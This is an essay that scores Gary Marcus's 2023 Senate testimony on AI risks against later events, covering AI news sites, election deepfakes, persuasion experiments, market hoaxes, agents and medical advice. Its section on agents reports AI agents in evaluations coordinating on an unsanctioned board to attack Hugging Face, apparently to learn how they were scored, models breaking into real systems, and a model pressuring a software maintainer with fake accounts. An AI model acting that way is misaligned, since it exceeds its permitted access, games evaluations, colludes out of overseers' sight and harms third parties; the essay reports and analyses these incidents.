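# Gary Marcus's May 2023 Senate testimony, scored against events

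## What Marcus told the Senate, and how to score it

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, and a long-standing critic of large language models. These systems, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text from statistical patterns in large collections of writing. On 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT was released, Marcus testified on the risks of AI before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. He warned of misinformation, market manipulation and unreliable systems, and he asked Congress for new institutions to deal with them. Comparing his testimony with events up to December 2026 requires rules for scoring, because he spoke as a worried witness rather than a forecaster.

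The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) is the official record of the hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut chaired it, with Josh Hawley of Missouri as the senior Republican. Blumenthal opened with a recording that sounded like him, but a voice-cloning program had made the audio and ChatGPT had written the words. Marcus testified alongside two executives. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said the benefits of its tools "vastly outweigh the risks", but he supported government licensing of the most powerful models. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

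Blumenthal introduced Marcus as someone who had anticipated many of AI's limitations "decades in advance". Marcus gave a more mixed account of his record near the end of the session. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, he had published an essay predicting that it would hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact), reason poorly about the physical world and about people, and be a good tool for misinformation. He counted the prediction about hallucinations as a success. Companies had withdrawn earlier chatbots after similar trouble, and he was surprised that Microsoft kept its chatbot Sydney on the market after it advised a journalist to get a divorce. Marcus called this a wake-up call, and in mid-February 2023 he largely stopped writing about technical questions to work on policy. By his own account, he had predicted the technology better than the companies' behavior, though two cases are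 thin evidence for a pattern.

### The statements

Marcus's testimony has several parts, which differ in content. His written statement opened with a fake news story that GPT-4 had made, about leaked memos and a Senate "secretly manipulated by extraterrestrial entities". He did not read the story aloud, although CMSWire's *OpenAI CEO Testifies on AI Safety and Ethics at US Senate Hearing* described him as beginning his testimony with it. In the transcript, he thanks the senators and goes straight to his warnings. Four weeks later, on 13 June, he answered follow-up questions from senators in *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023). His answers were almost all proposals, with a few remarks on what the technology could not yet do.

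| Where | Subject | Marcus's words | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral statement | Misinformation | "persuasive lies at a scale humanity has never seen before" | Can and will |
| Oral statement | Elections | "Outsiders will use them to affect our elections" | Will |
| Oral statement | Markets | Insiders will use them "to manipulate our markets" | Will |
| Oral statement | Hidden persuasion | "Chatbots will also clandestinely shape our opinions" | Will; "potentially" more than social media |
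| Oral statement | Denial of real evidence | "the more that anybody can deny anything" | Can, if false accusations by chatbots multiply |
| Oral statement | Medicine | "Poor medical advice could have serious consequences" | Could |
| Oral statement | Software that acts on the internet | "drastic and difficult-to-predict security consequences" | May well |
| Oral statement | Crime | Criminals are going "to create counterfeit people" | Will |
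| Answers at the hearing | Advertising | Hypertargeting is "definitely going to come" | Will |
| Answers at the hearing | News | The quality of the news market "is going to decline" | Will |
| Answers at the hearing | Medicine | "They're going to hallucinate medical advice" | Will |
| Answers at the hearing | Jobs | Artificial general intelligence "will replace a large fraction of human jobs" | Will, "in the long run", perhaps 50 years |
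| Answers at the hearing | AI that improves itself | "could happen in 2 years, it could happen in 20 years" | Could |
| Written statement | Fabricated news | GPT-4's story about extraterrestrials | Demonstration, not a forecast |
| Written answers, June 2023 | Chatbots and teenagers | "I don't see how current technology can fully avoid such things" | A limit on current systems |
| Written answers, June 2023 | AI that reasons about human values | "a long way away" | Forecast with no date |

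The table omits some of Marcus's most vivid examples because they had already happened when he testified. They supported his warnings, but he gets no credit for predicting them. One chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Another, open to millions of children, had coached a user who claimed to be 13 on how to hide from her parents a trip with a 31-year-old man.

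### The rules

The scoring depends largely on the verbs in the last column. A "will" statement is a forecast, and it fails if the event does not happen. A "can" statement is a claim about ability, so one convincing demonstration is enough to confirm it. "May" and "could" commit Marcus to very little, because he looks prescient if the harm occurs and has broken no promise if it doesn't. To offset that advantage, a "could" warning counts as not borne out if the harm has not appeared by December 2026, even though Marcus made no error in raising the possibility. Where he joined two verbs, as in "can and will create persuasive lies", the claim is scored by the stronger one.

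Marcus's proposals should be scored separately from his predictions, because he could ask for something without expecting it to happen. He had signed the open letter of spring 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yet when Senator Cory Booker said that nobody would pause, Marcus agreed, and explained that he had signed to draw attention to the problems. Anyone who scored the letter as a forecast would mark him wrong about something he had correctly predicted. In his June answers, he suggested a grace period of "perhaps three years", after which generative systems unable to identify and pay their sources would lose legal access to copyrighted work. That period was also part of a recommendation, so it shouldn't be scored as a dated prediction. Proposals, including the FDA-like safety review that headed his list of reforms, should be judged by whether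 anyone adopted them and whether later events strengthened the case for them.

A warning, by contrast, faces up to three tests. Occurrence is whether the thing happened at all. Scale is whether it was as large as he said, and effect is whether it did the damage he said it would. The line about persuasive lies shows why they have to stay apart. A handful of AI-written falsehoods would satisfy occurrence. They would not come near "a scale humanity has never seen before", and even an enormous volume of falsehood could leave voters' beliefs roughly where they were. Not every statement raises all three tests, and a warning that made no claim about scale cannot fail on scale. That leaves four possible verdicts:

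- Borne out: the warning passes every test that its own wording raises.
- Partly borne out: the thing happened, but it was smaller or less damaging than Marcus said, or good evidence on those points is lacking.
- Not borne out: it had not happened by December 2026, or the opposite had.
- Cannot be scored: no observable event would settle the matter. "Democracy itself is threatened" belongs here, since a threat can be real and never materialise.

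Forecasting researchers would prefer a number, usually the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster stated and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better. Marcus stated no probabilities, so his score would depend mostly on the numbers a scorer chose for him. If a scorer reads "definitely going to come" as 99 percent and the event happens, the score is (0.99 − 1)², or 0.0001. If the scorer reads it as 90 percent, the score is (0.90 − 1)², or 0.01, which is a hundred times worse. "May well" could be read as an even wider range of probabilities. Most of his warnings also had no deadline, so there is no date after which a scorer could conclude that the event did not happen and record a final 0.

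The verdicts also don't show how much insight a correct warning took. Nearly everyone in the room agreed about the risk to elections. Altman called the ability of models to manipulate and persuade one of his "areas of greatest concern", and Senator Amy Klobuchar described how ChatGPT had drafted a tweet sending voters to a made-up address. Blumenthal had listed disinformation, impersonation fraud and deepfakes (AI-made audio, images or video that falsely show real people or events) before any witness spoke. Marcus can be entirely right about such things without having shown special insight. His claim that litigants were starting to dismiss legitimate evidence as invented was more distinctive. Events can also favour one witness over another on jobs, where he and Altman openly disagreed. Altman expected "far greater jobs" after the transition, while Marcus thought that this time the old pattern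 of new work replacing old would eventually break.

### A worked example: targeted advertising

Hawley asked whether AI models trained on personal data would supercharge the competition for people's attention and allow individual targeting beyond anything yet imagined. Altman said that OpenAI did not "have an ad-based business model" and was not building profiles of its users, and that it would prefer they used ChatGPT less because it was short of computer chips. But he thought other companies "certainly will" use AI models to predict which ads a person would like, and said this was "already happening, in many ways". Marcus then said that hypertargeted advertising was "definitely going to come". He acknowledged that advertising had not been OpenAI's business, wondered what Microsoft had in mind, and guessed that such advertising might come through open-source models. Later Booker asked Altman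 directly whether OpenAI would ever carry ads. Altman replied, "I wouldn't say never." He said he liked subscriptions, but there might be people whom OpenAI wanted to serve and for whom "there's no other model that works".

The score for this forecast depends on what counts as hypertargeting. The word could loosely cover any AI model that predicts which ads a person will like, and according to Altman, companies were already using such models before Marcus spoke. A stricter definition includes only ads tailored to one person using what the system knows about them, for example from their conversations with a chatbot.

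Read loosely, the forecast passes the test of occurrence, but it then comes close to describing what already existed in 2023. Read strictly, it implies much more precision than advertisers had then, and Altman's remark does not show that they have since achieved it. Marcus gave no figure and claimed no particular damage, so scale and effect hardly affect the score. The verdict is partly borne out. Marcus's forecast was more modest than the question from Hawley that prompted it, which described a system that knows exactly what will hold each person's attention and can draw out a response. Testing that claim would require evidence about how people behave when they see the ads.

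Marcus earns little distinctive credit here because Altman had made nearly the same forecast moments earlier, about an industry that already depended on targeted ads. The guess about open-source models was Marcus's own, but he hedged it with "maybe", so it can't raise or lower his score much.

### Scoring by machine

In March 2026, David Goldblatt released a much larger attempt to grade Marcus, a dataset of 2,218 claims from 474 posts in Marcus's Substack newsletter, going back to May 2022. Two AI models, Claude and ChatGPT, scored the claims against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Writing as davegoldblatt in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, Goldblatt judged that Marcus was right more often than wrong on claims that evidence could settle, and at his best when specific and technical.

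Goldblatt gave part of the breakdown in a Hacker News discussion, reproduced on the reader site frontpage. The models marked 57 percent of 120 claims about hallucination as supported, and 41 percent of 63 claims that AI was a financial bubble as contradicted. He also said that the evidence most strongly contradicted Marcus's claims that deep learning, the technique underlying language models, was "hitting a wall", and that Marcus made these claims more often as the contradictions accumulated.

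These percentages are hard to check because Claude stored its verdicts without reasons or sources. When another user pressed him, Goldblatt agreed that there was "no per-claim evidence trail". He also acknowledged that having a language model grade claims about language models is circular. ChatGPT did a separate pass as a conservative cross-check, relying on AI companies' own documents. According to Goldblatt, the two agreed on the clearest groups of claims and differed on marginal ones. Another commenter found "supported" claims that were banal or simply opinions, such as that a cat holding a remote control should not have a human hand. Giving such a remark the same weight as a forecast of a market crash inflates the score of anyone who makes many safe observations. This is the same problem as giving credit for shared warnings, but on a larger scale.

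Luu took the opposite approach in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, which examines another critic of the AI industry. Zitron had said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company". Luu set the remark beside Meta's revenue, which rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025, so a reader can see the figures and dispute the inference. This method is slower, and it suits sixteen statements better than two thousand. Goldblatt's dataset covers Marcus's newsletter, not this hearing, so its percentages can't be used to score the testimony. Goldblatt found that specific technical criticisms held up better than sweeping forecasts, and that pattern may carry over, since Marcus brought both kinds to the Senate.

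## The warnings on misinformation, elections and hidden persuasion

### Bot-written news sites

Marcus told Senator Klobuchar that bots were already generating "something like 50 websites", and that there would be "much, much more of that". His source was NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard had found 150 such sites by the time it opened a tracking centre in 2023, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard To Track AI-Generated Misinformation*. A later count, reproduced in beSpacific's *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, was 794 sites in 16 languages. NewsGuard (2026) reported more than 3,000 on 12 March 2026, and five days later Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues reported 3,006 in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*. The count had reached about sixty times Marcus's figure in under three years.

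The counts aren't fully comparable. NewsGuard at first listed sites that AI wrote mostly or entirely, with little or no human oversight. In its 2026 system, software from Pangram Labs flags sites where AI produced a significant share of the content, and human analysts then remove the false positives. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* reported that the total had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. But doubling to 3,000 in a year averages only about 125 new sites a month. Either growth had recently sped up, or the software was finding sites that analysts had missed.

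A count of sites also doesn't show how many people read them. Many of these sites exist to collect advertising money, and NewsGuard describes their content as "often inaccurate", which is a much weaker charge than persuasive lying. Experiments provide better evidence that AI can produce persuasive falsehoods. The London School of Economics reported that researchers checked nearly half a million claims by political chatbots and found that arguments dense with information changed the most minds, but that accuracy tended to fall as the arguments became denser. Some of those errors were presumably accidental, but they still misinform readers who believe them.

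Marcus's forecast of many more bot-written sites is borne out. His warning of "persuasive lies at a scale humanity has never seen before" is partly borne out. The ability is real and the output has grown enormously, but a count of websites can't show that persuasive lies have reached an unprecedented scale. His forecast that the quality of the news market would decline is also partly borne out. Thousands of poor sites lower the average almost by definition, but NewsGuard's counts don't show whether readers ended up worse informed or local papers lost income to the bots.

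### Elections

People began using AI to deceive voters within months of the hearing. Two days before Slovakia's election of 30 September 2023, an audio clip spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes with a journalist. Both said it was fake. His party lost, and some commentators blamed the clip, but nobody measured how many votes it changed. In January 2024 the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged robocalls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats to save their votes for November. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate. Kramer was American, so the best-known US case doesn't fit Marcus's warning about outsiders, but Marcus had also said that insiders would manipulate "our political systems".

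The most dramatic outcome was in Romania, where the constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024 after intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the candidate Călin Georgescu. The documents were mainly about networks of accounts and paid influencers, so the case is weak evidence about generative AI. In October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly pulling out of Ireland's presidential race days before the vote, but she won in a landslide. According to NewsGuard's *Reports*, 34 TikTok accounts posted AI content attacking Péter Magyar, Viktor Orbán's main challenger, before Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026.

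These cases became famous because they were alarming, so they make a poor sample. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, searched more systematically for viral AI-made disinformation and deepfakes. They found 16 cases in the UK general election of July 2024 and 11 across the European Parliament and French elections that summer, with no clear sign that any had changed a result. For the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from a database that *Wired* magazine had compiled. Half involved no intent to deceive. Venezuelan journalists, for example, had used AI presenters to protect themselves from government reprisals. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made content similar to the deceptive half cheaply without AI. Both projects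 counted content and could not measure how many votes it changed.

Experiments can measure an effect on voters, but only on those who agree to take part. In one, American voters spent about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the pro-Harris bot moved Trump supporters almost four points towards her, and the pro-Trump bot moved Harris supporters more than two points towards him. The effects were larger when the researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

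Before a chatbot can persuade voters, a campaign has to get them to talk to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, therefore split persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, once they included the cost of reaching people, chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. That saving is useful to a campaign but far from revolutionary.

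The US midterms of November 2026 tested this on a large scale. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans responsible for about 90 percent of the spending. Some campaigns also used AI to text voters, mostly to hear from more of them but sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. One campaign reported that 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied to the chatbot and that 10 to 20 percent of those who replied, or two or three of every thousand voters targeted, stayed engaged for an hour or more.

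Tadepalli mainly argues that if AI advertisements had swayed voters, the side using them should have beaten its polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This evidence is suggestive at best, because polls miss for many reasons and a larger swing the other way could easily mask a small effect from AI. It does make a large effect hard to believe.

The Turing researchers themselves made the reasonable point that votes may be the wrong thing to measure. Voters who can't tell whether a recording is real may come to trust all recordings less, and that damage would not show up as a swing in votes. But trust in politics and the media changes for many reasons, so a slow decline is very hard to attribute to AI.

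Marcus said that outsiders would use AI "to affect our elections", and they tried. Since 2024, OpenAI has reported on influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations in its first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, and according to Tadepalli, many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The prediction is partly borne out. Marcus was right if "to affect" describes only the outsiders' aim, but evidence is lacking that they succeeded.

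### Hidden persuasion

Marcus's warning that chatbots would "clandestinely shape our opinions" drew on an experiment he cited in the appendix to his testimony. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant whose suggestions favored one side, and both their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned the same way. Marcus told Senator Hawley that training data might lead systems to manipulate people like this, "maybe not even intentionally".

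Later work supports the warning about deliberate persuasion better than the one about accidental persuasion. PsyPost described an experiment in which hidden instructions gave a chatbot a liberal or conservative slant, and participants weren't told it might be biased. A few exchanges on obscure subjects, such as the Lacey Act of 1900 (a US wildlife law), were enough to shift opinions. But *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared chatbots instructed to argue a side with chatbots that had only whatever political lean their makers had left in them. The instructions sharply increased persuasion. The natural lean had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. This counts against Marcus's claim that choices about data sets would have "enormous unseen influence", at least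 in short conversations, though years of daily use could have a different effect.

The largest effects come from chatbots that argue openly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and that 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later. That project covered 19 models and nearly 77,000 people, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, and each tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect. Simon notes that tailoring arguments to the individual did little. The evidence therefore supports Hawley's fear of individual targeting less than the simpler worry that a chatbot can draw on a great many facts.

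Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people who had strong incentives to persuade, including cash prizes of up to £1,000. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how much more their ratings shifted, on average, than those of a control group that chatted about a non-political topic.

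| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

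The AI's lead over the coached debaters seems to come from speed and volume. The debaters averaged 54 words a reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead fell to zero. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on people's actions as well as their stated beliefs. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

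None of that is clandestine, the word Marcus used. The most direct test of clandestine persuasion is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of change relative to how widely people's views differ. The open conversation moved it by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

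This comparison varies both secrecy and the amount of argument users heard. A user who rarely brought up the policy heard few arguments about it, whereas the open conversation was entirely about the policy. This hardly affects Marcus's score, since any company trying to sway its users in secret would face the same limit. Even a one-point effect could matter in a close vote if a popular chatbot pushed all its users in the same direction, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week.

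It is less clear whether hiding a chatbot's purpose makes it more persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign, and found in an experiment with 1,500 people that disclosing the intent to persuade made it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports some protection from a brief intervention. Perhaps the results differ because the case against a conspiracy theory can rest on facts that hold up no matter who presents them, while a campaign's motives give people a reason to doubt its claims.

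Marcus was right that chatbots can shape opinions, and he said so when there was much less evidence. But chatbots persuade best in long, open arguments that users have agreed to have, so "clandestinely" is the weakest word in his warning. He qualified his comparison with social media with "potentially", and studies that compare chatbots with advertisements don't settle whether it holds. Overall, his warning has been partly borne out.

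### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. Marcus said litigants had begun to do this, but his evidence was second-hand, from a "prominent lawyer" he had spoken to the previous Friday.

Before Marcus testified, a defendant in at least one prominent case had already argued that recorded evidence might be fake. In April 2023, Tesla's lawyers in a lawsuit over a fatal crash resisted questions about Elon Musk's recorded remarks on self-driving, partly on the grounds that the recordings might be deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument because it would let any famous person disown what they had said. Marcus therefore gets no credit for predicting the first such claims. He forecast that they would spread as chatbots produced more falsehoods, until "anybody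 can deny anything".

Trump used the tactic in August 2024, when he claimed that Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a crowd at Detroit's airport, although thousands of people had been there. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested such denials in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, in which politicians dismissed real scandals as misinformation. The politicians won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had watched a video of it. The experiments predate convincing AI video, so such denials may now work against video too.

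Courts also face the reverse problem of fake evidence presented as real. In September 2025 a California judge threw out a housing case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake video as testimony. Each such discovery makes false claims that real evidence is fake a little more plausible.

The committee that advises on the US federal rules of evidence has drafted a rule for these disputes. A party that called an item a deepfake would first have to show that a jury could reasonably find it fabricated. Only then would the other side have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. The first step is meant to counter the liar's dividend, because a bare accusation would have no effect. In 2025 the committee kept this draft in reserve and sought public comment on a different rule, which covers the reliability of evidence that a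 party openly presents as machine-made.

One reason for holding back was that few deepfake disputes had reached the courts. That weakens Marcus's claim to senators that such allegations "undermine the abilities of juries to decide what or who to believe". People do make these allegations, and the experiments give some reason to think they can influence voters. But there is still no evidence that they have confused juries, so this warning too is partly borne out.

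## The warnings on markets, cyberattacks, medical advice and the pace of AI

### Markets

Marcus told the senators that insiders would use AI "to manipulate our markets", but he never explained how. He came closest late in the hearing when, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he linked market manipulation to "counterfeit people", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase for AI systems that pass as human. In his June answers, Marcus suggested that one director at a new agency might handle "misuse for market-manipulation", again without explaining how it would happen.

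It's also unclear who Marcus meant by "insiders." He contrasted them with outsiders who would interfere in elections, so he may have meant Americans in general rather than people with privileged access to a company or an exchange. So the evidence has to cover both financial insiders who use AI to move prices and anyone who moves them with an AI-made hoax.

On 22 May 2023, six days after the hearing, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. According to an Associated Press fact check carried by Dogwood, the Russian state-backed outlet RT shared the claim with more than three million followers, and a verified account posing as part of Bloomberg News also shared it. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell about 0.3 percent just after 10 a.m. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) called this possibly the first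 time an AI-generated image had moved the market.

Reports differ on the size of the fall. Snopes cites a drop of 0.26 percent four minutes after one prominent post, and says only that the photo "may have" caused it. The Express Tribune's *Fake image of Pentagon blast sparks US stock market panic* (2023) gives 0.15 percent and reports that the index was back in positive territory by 10:11. WSB-TV reproduced a post in which the Kobeissi Letter, a market newsletter, claimed a fall of 30 points and a "$500 billion market cap swing". The index stood near 4,200, so 30 points would have been about 0.7 percent, more than double either of the other figures. By comparison, a fall of 0.3 percent in companies then worth roughly $35 trillion comes to about $100 billion.

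Prices recovered quickly. Kertscher, writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, notes that the local fire department denied the explosion just before 10:30. If The Express Tribune's time is right, prices had recovered more than fifteen minutes earlier. Fortune (2023) asked what a bad actor could have done in the interval, but nobody is known to have traded on the image. In April 2025, just one line of text falsely reporting that Donald Trump was considering a pause in tariffs moved the same index by several percent within minutes.

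Enforcement cases from 2026 mostly involve fraudsters using the promise of AI to attract investors. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports that hundreds of small investors lost more than $15 million in fake AI stock-trading schemes, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes an SEC suit over $12.5 million taken from more than 300 people. The SEC alleges that two shell entities impersonated advisers at Raymond James and Citadel Securities and sold access to AI trading signals that never existed. Such schemes steal from customers and don't need to move market prices.

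Deepfake share promotions are closer to what Marcus described. India's National Stock Exchange warned in April 2024 about fake videos of its chief executive recommending shares, and in 2025 scammers used a deepfake of the *Financial Times* columnist Martin Wolf to draw people into investment groups. There is no measurement of either episode's effect on prices.

In a 2025 working paper, the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji let trading algorithms learn by trial and error in a simulated market. The algorithms ended up trading less aggressively against one another and earning more than competition should allow, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to collude. Nobody has shown that this is happening on a real exchange, but if it did, it would be hard to prosecute under existing law, because prosecutors usually look for an agreement or an intent to manipulate.

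Marcus warned that insiders would use AI to manipulate markets. There is no well-documented case of this in a US market, so the warning is not borne out. It would be partly borne out if it covered AI-made hoaxes by anyone, since one moved the market for a few minutes in May 2023. This is one of the less certain verdicts, because successful manipulation is hard to detect.

### Agents and cyberattacks

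Marcus's warning about Auto-GPT was better founded. Auto-GPT, a free program released in March 2023, was an early agent, an AI system that takes actions such as running code or using websites. It fed GPT-4's output back into the model so that it could pursue a goal over many steps. Marcus said it "may well have drastic and difficult-to-predict security consequences", and told Senator Mazie Hirono that it frightened him. His written appendix described such tools as ineffective at the time, which was fair because Auto-GPT often got stuck repeating itself. He worried about what the design would lead to once the models improved.

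AI agents improved a great deal after the testimony. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In June, another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September, and the prime minister called its direct effects minor.

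Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four similar incidents between July and September. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and the models broke into real systems. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. In replays of the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attack, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This is a strong example of "difficult-to-predict" behavior.

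People have also used agents for deliberate attacks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. A year later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and on 5 December the FBI warned that such campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen.

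The security warning is borne out, though whether the consequences were "drastic" is debatable. Hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered, which is drastic in the ordinary sense of the word, and attackers are now using similar tools against infrastructure. The known damage from the incidents at the AI companies was fairly small, so someone who judges by damage alone would mark the warning partly borne out. It deserves more credit than most of the others because Marcus was the only witness to bring up Auto-GPT, although Altman raised a similar general worry when he mentioned testing whether a model could copy itself "into the wild".

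His forecast that criminals would create counterfeit people also came true. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call on which the other participants were deepfakes. Marcus deserves less credit for this forecast because Blumenthal had already raised impersonation fraud, and criminals had been cloning voices for several years.

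### Medical and emotional advice

Marcus flatly predicted that chatbots were "going to hallucinate medical advice", some of it good and some bad. He said that poor advice "could have serious consequences" and that the country should be very concerned about people using chatbots as "ersatz therapists".

OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT health questions. A survey published in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2025 found that about 13 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for advice when sad, angry or nervous, and most of them said it had helped.

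The accuracy of chatbots' medical advice depends heavily on who is asking. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what the condition might be and where to seek care. When the researchers gave the chatbots the full descriptions, the chatbots identified a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People using the same chatbots did so only about a third of the time, no better than a control group that could use search engines or any other method they chose. Users left out details and didn't always choose the right suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and later ones may produce better follow-up questions.

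Professionals seem to get more out of the technology. OpenAI and Penda Health studied nearly 40,000 patient visits at Penda's clinics in Kenya and reported in 2025 that clinicians with an AI assistant checking their work made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, but counting only the harms would give a misleading picture.

Serious harm has occurred, though ChatGPT's role in the best-known medical case is unclear. In August 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and spent three weeks in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. The doctors never saw his conversation, but when they put a similar question to an older version of ChatGPT, its answer mentioned bromide without a specific health warning.

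Marcus's forecast about hallucinated advice has come true, and individual cases bear out his warning about serious consequences. The number of such cases is unknown, but Marcus didn't give a number either.

Emotional support is harder to judge, because a chatbot that comforts thousands of people may fail one of them disastrously. Researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot they had built for therapy, in a trial of 210 adults published in March 2025. Symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among those who used it, much more than among people on a waiting list. But the researchers monitored Therabot's messages, and most people confide in general chatbots that are neither built for therapy nor monitored in this way. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With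 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week.

That number affects how much the lawsuits can show, because some users in such distress would die whatever the chatbot did. A complaint also gives only one side's account, but the allegations closely resemble the examples Marcus gave the Senate. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that November, four of them over suicides.

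In his June answers, Marcus wrote that current technology could not "fully avoid such things" with teenagers unless companies restricted access by age. That looks right. After the Raine suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and in November 2025 Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat. Events partly support his concern about chatbots as substitute therapists. A huge number of people use them this way and some have apparently come to harm, but there is no good evidence on whether the overall effect is harmful.

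### Was litigation too slow?

Hawley's own remedy was to let people sue. Marcus didn't want to rule out litigation, but he thought it would be too slow for many of the senators' concerns, since it "can take a decade or more". When Hawley asked whether it would really be slower than Congress, Marcus said that "in some ways" it would.

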